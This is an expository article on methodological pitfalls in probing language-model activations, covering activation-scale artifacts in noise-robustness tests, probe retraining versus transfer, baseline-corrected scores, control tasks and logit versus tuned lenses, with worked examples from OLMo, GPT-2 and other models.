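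The researcher adds Gaussian noise to the activation vector, drawing an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. *Critical noise*, written $\sigma^*$, is the smallest $\sigma$ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. A layer with low critical noise is called *fragile*. Critical noise is meant to measure how securely the layer encodes the property. Reblitz-Richardson expects this to depend on how far apart the two classes lie and on how many directions in the activations carry the same information.

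### The experiment

OLMo-2 1B is a small, open, 16-layer language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Reblitz-Richardson used 37 checkpoints from early in its training, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones in 240 matched pairs. In one pair, the moral sentence describes a manager promoting the most qualified candidate despite personal ties, and the neutral sentence describes a manager promoting the candidate who applied first. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes on 192 of the pairs, without noise, and tested them on the other 48.

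The standard test uses five noise levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A layer whose probe accuracy never falls below 0.6 gets the maximum, 10. The protocol averages accuracy over ten random draws at each level because a single draw gives unstable results for individual layers, according to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026).

Mean accuracy rose from 0.59 before training to 0.94 at step 4,000 and then hardly changed. Critical noise kept changing, as these averages from the first version of the study show.

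| Step | Mean accuracy | Critical noise, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 15,000 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Early layers seemed to become brittle while late layers stayed robust, a change that didn't show up in accuracy. But the values of 10.0 are only lower limits, because the measurement was capped at 10. In the revised version, which has no cap, late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, and the mean over all layers fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after accuracy had leveled off. Five checkpoints of a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, showed a similar difference between early and late layers. If that model's activations also grow with depth, though, the result doesn't rule out an effect of activation scale.

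### How scale produces the difference

A linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations. Suppose a sentence's activation vector lies at distance $m$ from the boundary, on the correct side. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can push the vector across, and this part has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many coordinates the vector has. The probe therefore still classifies the sentence correctly with probability

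$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If all sentences lie equally far from the boundary, accuracy falls to 0.6 when $m/\sigma$ is 0.253. Critical noise is then about 3.95 times the distance $m$.

Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten makes that distance ten times as long, so critical noise also rises tenfold. The layer still carries exactly the same information. Critical noise is thus a product,

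$$\sigma^* = s \times r,$$

where $s$ is the layer's activation scale (its RMS) and $r$ is its relative tolerance, meaning the critical noise in multiples of that RMS. In the psychologists' terms, $s$ acts like a loading that differs between groups, so raw critical noise lacks metric invariance across layers.

Two invented layers have the early and late activation scales of OLMo-2 1B. In both, the sentences lie 3.5 times the RMS from the boundary.

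| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| RMS | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Distance from the boundary | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| Raw critical noise | 1.8 | 13.8 |
| Critical noise divided by RMS | 13.8 | 13.8 |

The raw values differ by a factor of 7.7, which is 1.0 divided by 0.13. On the five-level grid, the early layer would score 3, the next level above 1.8, and the late layer would score 10, the maximum. The ratio would then be 3.3, so a coarse grid with a ceiling can also make an artifact of scale look smaller than it is.

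A probe can tolerate noise 13.8 times the size of the activations in OLMo-2 1B because the activations have 2,048 coordinates and nearly all the noise runs parallel to the probe's decision boundary, where it doesn't change the prediction. A vector with 2,048 coordinates is about 45 times as long as the RMS of its coordinates, so a distance of 3.5 times the RMS is about 8% of the vector's length.

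### The result after rescaling

The correction is to divide each layer's activations by their RMS before adding the noise, or equivalently to multiply the noise by that RMS. This is a per-unit calibration, whereas the original test used the same noise levels for all layers. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) summarizes the effect on the main results.

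| Result | Raw noise | Noise relative to each layer's RMS |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers' critical noise divided by early layers' | 7 to 15 | About 1.8 to 2 |
| Mean critical noise after accuracy leveled off | Fell from 18.3 to 4.7 | About flat, from 13.8 to 15.0 |

The depth ordering also failed at 8 of the 37 checkpoints. The sizes roughly agree with the derivation, because dividing a raw ratio of 15 by a scale ratio of 7.7 gives 1.9.

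Reblitz-Richardson withdrew the claim that critical noise declines after accuracy levels off. That decline had been the study's main example of a change that doesn't show up in accuracy. With the correction, this probe's average critical noise is nearly as flat as its accuracy over the same period. Individual layers may still change in ways that aren't visible in the average, but the raw curve is no longer evidence that they do.

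### The same layer at two checkpoints

Raw critical noise can mislead even when each layer is compared only with itself at different checkpoints. The raw mean over the same 16 layers fell nearly fourfold during training, while the rescaled mean stayed nearly flat, rising by 9%. This contradicts the revised study's advice to use raw critical noise for comparisons within a layer, which assumes that the problem arises only when comparing different layers.

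Some layers' activation scales must have changed, because the raw mean tolerance fell while the rescaled mean stayed flat. Early and middle layers lost raw tolerance, so with constant scales they would have lost relative tolerance too, and late layers would have had to gain enough relative tolerance to keep the rescaled mean flat. Because late layers have the largest activations, their gain would have outweighed the other layers' loss in raw units, and the raw mean would have risen. If all layers had about the same relative tolerance, their typical activation scale would have had to shrink roughly fourfold.

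Raw critical noise values from the same layer are comparable only if the layer's activations have the same scale in both measurements. The scale is the same when two probes for different properties read the layer at the same checkpoint on the same sentences, but it may change with further training.

The study's comparison of fine-tuned models has the same weakness. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, template sentences such as "Stealing is wrong," and writing by Darwin as a control with no moral theme. The probes' peak accuracies were almost identical, but their mean critical noise differed.

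| Further training on | Peak probe accuracy | Mean raw critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.74 | 7.38 |
| Darwin | 0.75 | 6.94 |
| Moral template sentences | 0.75 | 5.63 |

With noise scaled to the RMS, the three corpora kept the same order, but about two thirds of the gap disappeared. In this one experiment, then, the raw results supported a claim about the order of the corpora but not about the size of the difference. Reblitz-Richardson attributed the raw gap to the model memorizing the templates and so forming narrow features that noise easily disrupts. That can explain only about a third of the gap. The rest reflects differences in activation scale between the fine-tuned models, even though the comparison used the same layer in each model.

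Repeating the analysis on different splits of the data doesn't remove the effect of activation scale. Reblitz-Richardson used four random splits of a harder set of moral sentences and found that mean critical noise fell from 4.65 to 2.46 between steps 7,000 and 30,000, a drop much larger than the variation between splits. But all four splits used the same checkpoints, with the same changes in activation scale, so their agreement shows only that the raw measurement is repeatable.

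### Comparing different models

The effect of scale can be just as large between models. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces each MLP block with many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared OLMo-2 1B, which has ordinary MLP blocks, with OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token. The best layer's probe was 99% accurate in both models, but mean critical noise was 3.81 in OLMo-2 and 0.92 in OLMoE, a ratio of about 4.2.

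Reblitz-Richardson traced the gap to the experts' combined output, which is on average 74 times smaller than an ordinary MLP block's, and described raw critical noise as a "scale meter." Scale also explains a difference within OLMoE. The router, which chooses the experts, had a mean critical noise of 9.56, compared with 0.6 for the experts' combined output. The router's values are around 0.5, while the combined output has a standard deviation below 0.01 in the first nine layers, so the difference is not evidence that the router encodes moral content more securely.

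*Output Dilution* nevertheless concludes that the mixture-of-experts design makes a model's moral representations permanently fragile. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* gives a reason to doubt this, because most of the raw gap it found between OLMo-2 and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, was again an effect of scale. With separate probes for six moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty, OLMo-2 tolerated about 2.3 times as much raw noise as OLMoE. When the noise was scaled to each layer's RMS, the ratio was about 1.2, with means of 10.0 for OLMo-2 and 8.2 for OLMoE.

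The remaining factor of 1.2 may be too low, because this experiment also assigned the highest tested noise level to any layer that never failed. If that level was 10, as in the standard test, a mean of 10.0 implies that every OLMo-2 layer received the maximum score. Testing higher noise levels would show whether the true ratio is larger.

Comparisons of the six categories within one model are better justified, because all six probes use activations from the same layers. That study could not reliably separate the categories within either model. The averages give most weight to layers with large activations, where raw critical noise is highest, so a difference confined to the early layers would be hard to detect.

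### What dividing by the RMS leaves uncorrected

Late layers still tolerated about twice as much noise as early ones after rescaling, but Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that this difference is real. The RMS corrects for the overall size of the activations but not for the shape of their covariance, which is how their variation is spread across directions.

Suppose every coordinate of a 2,048-coordinate vector has size 1, so the RMS is 1. If one coordinate grows to 100, the RMS rises to about 2.4. Noise scaled to the RMS is then 2.4 times as large in every coordinate, including those the probe uses. If the large coordinate carries no moral information, the layer looks 2.4 times as fragile even though its encoding of that information hasn't changed. This kind of error could produce a difference as large as the one that remains, or hide a larger one.

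The *participation ratio* gives a rough count of the directions that share the variance:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. For one set of activations, Reblitz-Richardson found ratios of 43 in OLMo-3 7B, 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 in Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly all the variance in the Qwen activations therefore lay along a single direction, so their overall scale says little about the directions a probe might use. The OLMo figure suggests that the problem is milder there, although the shape can still differ between layers.

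Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation, instead of all of them by one RMS, raised the three ratios to 94, 89 and 39. This standardization reduces the influence of huge coordinates, but it can also remove real structure. If a model encodes a property strongly in a few high-variance coordinates, standardization makes them no larger than the rest. Reblitz-Richardson recommends checking whether a conclusion holds both with standardization and after removing the dominant coordinates. In one test of refusal in language models, the two methods led to opposite conclusions.

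### When raw noise is the right measure

Raw noise is appropriate when the disturbance a researcher cares about has a fixed absolute size. Some analog chips, for example, compute with physical signals that pick up noise from the circuit. If that noise is the same size in every layer, a layer with larger activations is less affected by it, and dividing by the RMS would hide that advantage.

*Walking Noise* (2022), an earlier test from research on such hardware, injects noise into one layer at a time. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the test's summary measure, the *midpoint noise level*, as the noise at which the network has lost half of its achievable accuracy. This measure uses the accuracy of the whole network, so it also reflects what later layers do with the disturbed activations. Critical noise doesn't, because a probe reads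 the noisy activations directly and the rest of the model doesn't affect the result.

Inside an ordinary digital model, relative noise is usually the better choice. In a pre-norm model, how much a disturbance affects a block depends on the disturbance's size relative to the residual stream. OLMo 2 is less clear. Kim, Lee and colleagues list it among the models that normalize both the inputs and the outputs of blocks, but Reblitz-Richardson says it normalizes only the outputs. If the input isn't normalized, the absolute size of the stream can affect what an MLP block computes. It doesn't affect a linear probe if the researcher trains the probe equally well at every scale.

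The same choice arises in *APEX* (2026), a method that adds Gaussian noise after every layer's activation function and measures how the network's output varies. It uses one noise setting for the whole network, so layers with small activations receive a larger relative disturbance. This is sensible for studying how the network responds to a uniform disturbance, but it is a poor way to find out which layer's information is most robust to noise.

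### How the error came to light

The first version of the study, published on June 9, 2026, included the difference between early and late layers among its main findings. According to Reblitz-Richardson, a reviewer who lacked the context of the earlier working sessions found the error when re-reading the results after publication. The people and tools in those sessions had gone over the same result many times without flagging a problem. The account mistakenly describes the late layers as more fragile, whereas the published finding was that the early layers were.

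Reblitz-Richardson's written procedure for checking measurements did not catch the error either, and the account does not claim that it would have done so in advance. But Reblitz-Richardson had already identified the necessary test in the limitations section of the first version, after warning that activation norms vary across layers and checkpoints. The test was a control with RMS-scaled noise, which Reblitz-Richardson said could undercut the finding and acknowledged not having run.

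## Probe accuracy against what the input already gives away

Probe accuracies from different layers, checkpoints and datasets are not always directly comparable, even though accuracy ranges from the guessing rate to 1 in every layer. Accuracy depends on whether the researcher retrained the probe for each unit being compared, and on how well the input text alone predicts the answer. Unlike the amount of noise a probe tolerates, accuracy hardly depends on a layer's activation scale, because retraining the probe adjusts its weights to that scale.

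### Raw and normalized activations

Vigneaux and colleagues checked how much the scale of activations matters to a retrained probe. They used *structural probes*, which map a sentence's activation vectors into a smaller space where words with a close grammatical link lie close together. The score is the share of grammatical links that can be recovered from the distances between words in this space. In GPT-2, they trained one set of probes on the raw residual stream and another on the same vectors after layer normalization, the form the next block receives.

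The best score was 0.7755 with raw activations and 0.7741 with normalized ones. Normalization lowered the score by 0.005 on average across depths, and the difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the norm of the stream grows sharply. Only one probe was trained at each point, so a difference as small as the 0.0014 between the best scores is not evidence for either version.

GPT-2's normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. The shift cancels because the probe uses only differences between vectors, and the probe's matrix can reproduce the subtraction and the gains. The matrix cannot reproduce the division, because the standard deviation varies from token to token and the matrix is the same for all of them. Retraining therefore corrects for a scale factor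 common to a whole layer, but not for one that differs between tokens.

### Retraining a probe or moving it

Training a new probe at each layer or checkpoint (per-unit calibration) shows whether a classifier of that kind can recover the property from that unit. Training one probe and applying it unchanged elsewhere (shared calibration) shows whether the other unit encodes the property in the same way. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses fitted probes to measure whether a model's internal states distinguish human from AI-written text, and transferred probes to test whether two checkpoints represent that distinction in the same way.

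Training a new probe at a later checkpoint can give a very different accuracy from reusing the old one. Suppose a probe separates two classes whose averages each lie two standard deviations from its boundary, which gives an accuracy of 97.7%. At a later checkpoint the classes are just as far apart, but the direction that separates them has a cosine of 0.45 with the old direction. A new probe is still 97.7% accurate. The old probe picks up only 0.45 of the separation, or 0.9 standard deviations, so its accuracy falls to 81.6%, even if its boundary is still midway between the classes and the variation is equal in all directions. A change this large is realistic, since *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports an average cosine of roughly 0.45 between directions taken before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

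In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared a fixed probe with retrained probes while a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each prompt paired several names with tasks and then asked for one name's task, which the probe had to predict from the residual stream. The accuracy of a probe trained before reinforcement learning fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Retraining recovered about half of the apparent loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap between the two probes does not separate the effect of a change in the representation's direction from that of lost information. Even the smaller fall is uncertain, because another measurement on the same training run showed no trend in the accuracy of retrained probes.

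Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often makes an old probe unreliable, but quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, mostly does not. When a probe failed, the signal was usually still there, but the probe's direction no longer matched it. A researcher using only the old probe could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had lost the information.

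A researcher who looks only at the scores of retrained probes would miss changes in the directions those probes use. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained probes for nine language tasks on checkpoints of BERT, an early language model from Google. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the probes' directions turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. They were still turning by 5 to 20 degrees at the end of training, when most scores had nearly leveled off.

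How well a probe transfers between layers depends on the property it is trained to read. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to read the value of a number from single layers of a small Llama model. The probes also worked well on other layers, both nearby and distant, except the first and the last. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for a model's preferences that transferred well among the later layers but poorly between early and late layers.

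Using one probe everywhere, with the same weights and the same cutoff, assumes something like scalar invariance. The preference study tested transfer less strictly, by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual preferences. Multiplying every prediction in a late layer by ten, or adding a constant to each, would not change that correlation. A high correlation therefore shows that the original probe's direction still ranks the options well, but not that a prediction of 2 means the same strength of preference in both layers.

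### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Neither kind of calibration shows how much of a score the input gives away. The guessing rate can also be hard to choose. In some of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, the prompt contained six of the 25 possible answers. Guessing from the full list would be right 4% of the time, but guessing among the six in the prompt would be right 17% of the time. For the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, probe accuracy was 9.6 times the lower rate but only 2.3 times the higher one. When probes were tested on reading the final value of a variable in a computer program, their accuracy reached about three times the lower guessing rate and no more than about 1.2 times the higher one.

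Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general correction. It uses $R^2$, the share of a target's variance that a probe's predictions explain. Let $T$ be the target, $I$ everything the model receives as input, and $O$ some simple part of that input which the researcher chooses in advance. The *floor* and the *ceiling* are the highest $R^2$ that anyone could reach from $O$ and from $I$:

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

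The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the corrected score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe with $U = 0$ predicts the target only as well as the simple inputs do, and one with $U = 1$ recovers all the information the input contains about the target.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of one effect. Each study $i$ had an estimate and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures the estimate's random error. The true effect also varied between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model did not receive and had to infer from the scatter of the estimates. The target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, $\log \sum_i 1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the estimates.

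Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance made up most of the scatter, raising its median share from 0.31 to 0.71. This made the estimates less informative about $\tau^2$.

| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| $U$ | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of what was available on the new data as on the original data. Most of the drop in the raw scores came from the lower ceiling, so the scores alone would wrongly suggest that the model represented the target much less well on the new data. The model's own error did get much worse relative to the best possible, going from within 3% of it on the original data to more than twice it on the new data. $U$ doesn't capture this change because it measures what a probe can recover from the activations,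 not what the model does with it.

$U$ becomes unreliable when little headroom remains, whether because the floor has risen or because the ceiling has fallen. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, an error of 0.01 in the probe's score changes $U$ by 0.2.

Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models, using accuracy in place of $R^2$ where the target was a category. One set of probes predicted users' age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short strings of text from the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' accuracy is little evidence that the model had inferred these attributes.

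Another probe read the board from a model trained on moves in Othello, a game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. With the labels "mine," "theirs" and "empty," it was 99% accurate. A classifier that knew who had placed each disc, but ignored flips, was 81% accurate, so the probe recovered 92% of the headroom between that score and perfect accuracy. The two kinds of probe have almost the same raw scores, but only the Othello score is much higher than a classifier can reach from simple inputs.

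The result depends on the choice of $O$, since a richer set of simple inputs raises the floor. Underestimating either the floor or the ceiling makes $U$ too high. For most of the published probes, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which can only lower $U$.

### Where the correction changes a comparison

Garg's correction cannot reorder the layers of a network if the dataset and the target stay the same. All the layers then have the same floor and ceiling, and the correction subtracts the floor from every score and divides by the difference between the ceiling and the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.40, the ceiling is 0.90 and three layers score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. Their corrected scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The order is unchanged, and the gap between the second and third layers is still twice the gap between the first and second. Only the ratios change, so the second layer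 now scores twice as much as the first instead of 1.2 times as much. The same holds for checkpoints tested on the same data.

The correction matters when the floor or ceiling differs, for example between datasets or targets. Garg applied it to scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in cells. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom (57% and 52%).

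Baselines can also differ between layers if the labels do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would lead to a correct answer. The success rate was specific to each task and layer, so the study built a separate baseline for each combination. Its stricter baseline shuffled which states succeeded but kept the success rate at every position in the text, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

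### The order in which properties appear

Researchers often date when a property appears in training by the step at which a probe first passes a fixed accuracy. In the study of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson used a threshold of 0.70, averaged over all layers, for four probes. The first three distinguished moral from neutral sentences, positive from negative sentiment ("excellent food" against "terrible food"), and grammatical from scrambled sentences. The fourth, called compositional, used mild words whose moral weight depends on context, as in lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The word-only baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that sees which words a sentence contains but not their order.

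| Probe | Word-only baseline | First step at 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The steps follow the order of the baselines exactly, highest first, so they may not reflect a developmental sequence in which the model learns moral words first and grammar last. For moral words, the threshold is 0.16 below the accuracy achievable from the words alone, while for syntax it is 0.11 above. Passing it therefore requires much more of the model for syntax than for moral words.

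A fixed threshold can produce such a sequence even when two properties develop in step. Suppose the accuracy of two probes starts at 0.50 and rises toward 0.96 for one and 0.77 for the other, with both always the same fraction of the way up. The first passes 0.70 when both are 43% of the way up, and the second only at 74%. The second would never reach a threshold of 0.80, so its property would seem never to develop.

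The order of the last two probes is also uncertain because the compositional probe passed 0.70 at step 4,000 on two random splits of the data and at step 7,000 on two others, and Reblitz-Richardson tested syntax on only one split.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the order does not separate compositional meaning from easy vocabulary, and so relies on a transfer test. The compositional sentences come in four kinds that share almost no contrasting words. Probes trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth were 84.8% accurate in the finished model, compared with 59.8% for a word-only classifier. Accuracy on this test exceeded the word-only score by step 2,000 and 70% by step 3,000. The onset for the same property and threshold is therefore step 3,000 or step 5,000, depending on the test.

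### Control tasks and description length

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by training a second probe on a *control task*, which gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorizing each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

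Unlike Garg's correction, selectivity can change how layers rank, because the researcher trains a control probe on each layer's own activations. Suppose an early layer scores 0.97 on the real task and 0.80 on the control, and a later layer scores 0.95 and 0.65. Subtracting the control score from the real one gives the later layer the higher selectivity, 0.30 against 0.17. That may only mean that words are easier to identify in the early layer, which makes their control labels easier to memorize.

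*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which extracts linguistic properties by prompting the model, ran into a related difficulty. It reports that its method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The study traces the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language, since a control task always gives "love" the same label even though it can be a noun or a verb in English.

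*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. Some newer studies change the design. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses probes that predict how common a phrase is, and no phrase occurs in both the training and the test data, so memorizing phrases doesn't help. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that is given only short strings of characters from the text, which amounts to a floor in Garg's sense.

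Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it is high when only a complicated probe can extract the property.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used this measure on BERT because accuracy-like scores were misleading at the start of training. Probes on the untrained model already scored above 60% on parts of speech, probably by memorizing the random but fixed vector of each word. They therefore divided each code length by its value for the untrained model, so every task starts at 100%. The code for parts of speech kept getting shorter after the ordinary score had leveled off at around step 10,000. However, the ratio has no equivalent of Garg's ceiling, so a fall to 50% may be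 nearly all the compression possible for one task and only a small part of it for another.

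## Reading predictions out of intermediate layers

Every language model has a trained readout that turns the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. Researchers can apply this readout to earlier layers to see at what depth a prediction forms. The depth they find can depend on whether they use the same readout at every layer or adjust it for each one.

### The logit lens

After its last block, a transformer normalizes the residual stream and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with the residual stream $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

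$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}_f$ is the model's final normalization. The model's real output also includes the vectors $F_k$ that the remaining blocks add to the stream:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f\big(h_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k\big)\Big).$$

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that the logit lens in effect assumes this sum is zero. Its result is exactly the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining blocks. Researchers often want to know instead whether the layer contains the information needed for the prediction.

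The logit lens is a shared calibration because it applies the same readout to every layer, though training fitted that readout to the last one. Growth of the residual stream does little harm because the activations are normalized, but changes in direction matter more. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the covariance of the activations differs more between layers that are further apart, and often changes sharply at the last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers.

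They also measured the lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over many texts and comparing the result with the model's average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average outputs of two quite different models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

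### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues adds a correction for each layer, in the form of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix allows for a change of coordinates between layer $\ell$ and the last layer. The constant stands in for the average of what the remaining blocks add, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize

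$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens},\ell}\big)\big],$$

the average divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. The target is the model's own output instead of the correct next token, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts that the model lacks. This is a per-unit calibration, like the probes refitted at each layer, but every layer keeps the same output matrix.

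In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. The tuned lens also predicted text consistently better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They removed individual directions from the activations in layer 18 of Pythia 410M, and the directions that affected the lens's output more also tended to affect the model's output more (rank correlation 0.89). This is evidence that the lens doesn't rely on features that the model doesn't use. But the lens could still combine the features they share in a way that the model does only in later layers.

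### A rotation and a reversal

Suppose a model answers questions with yes or no, and its final readout gives "yes" when a vector's first coordinate is positive. A middle layer already stores the answer, but in the second coordinate. Its first coordinate stores something unrelated, such as whether the question is in capital letters. All the vectors have an RMS of 1, so normalizing their size changes nothing. The fitted readout first turns each vector clockwise by 90 degrees, which moves the answer into the first coordinate.

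| Correct answer | Vector in middle layer | Shared readout | Vector after rotation | Fitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | Yes | (1, −1) | Yes |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | No | (1, 1) | Yes |
| No | (1, −1) | Yes | (−1, −1) | No |
| No | (−1, −1) | No | (−1, 1) | No |

The shared readout is right half the time, no better than guessing, although the layer contains the whole answer and the fitted readout is always right. A researcher who used only the logit lens would conclude that the answer forms later than it does.

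The fitted readout can make the opposite error. Suppose the model's task is to give the opposite of a word, and the middle layer stores only the input word, with a first coordinate of 1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold". Later blocks reverse the sign. The shared readout returns the input word, which is always wrong, while the fitted readout learns to multiply by −1 and is always right, even though no block has yet computed the opposite. In two dimensions, multiplying by −1 is a 180-degree rotation, so a change of coordinates and a step of the computation can be mathematically identical.

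A real tuned lens has less freedom than this, because one affine map has to serve all kinds of text. It can't turn a word into its opposite only when the prompt asks for that, but it can learn regularities that hold across texts, such as which token usually follows another. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses at every depth of a 12-layer model. At the embedding, before any block had run, the logit lens predicted the next token correctly 0.7% of the time and the tuned lens 3.5%. A lens that ignored the activations and always predicted "the" could do about as well as the tuned lens did there, since "the" makes up 4% to 5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that the tuned lens also skips intermediate steps of a computation more than the logit lens does.

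### The depth at which predictions form

*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) used only the logit lens on GPT-2 and found that the correct next token appears roughly in the middle layers. The figures from *Darkness Visible* show how much such a result can depend on the lens and the cutoff.

| After layer | Logit lens accuracy | Tuned lens accuracy |
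|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both lenses rank these layers in the same order, but accuracy first passes 10% at layer 6 with the logit lens and at layer 2 with the tuned lens. It first passes half its final value at layer 8 with the logit lens and at layer 7 with the tuned lens, so this cutoff shrinks the gap from four layers to one. The accuracy gain from one layer to the next also depends on the lens. The last block adds 4.6 percentage points with the logit lens and 1.7 with the tuned lens.

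A larger shift appears in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), which traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst". The relevant steps were visible only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with the tuned lens. The paper concludes that the middle layers compute the opposite and the last layers choose the word. That may be right, but seeing the steps in earlier layers isn't enough to establish it, because a fitted lens can make a result readable before the model has finished computing it.

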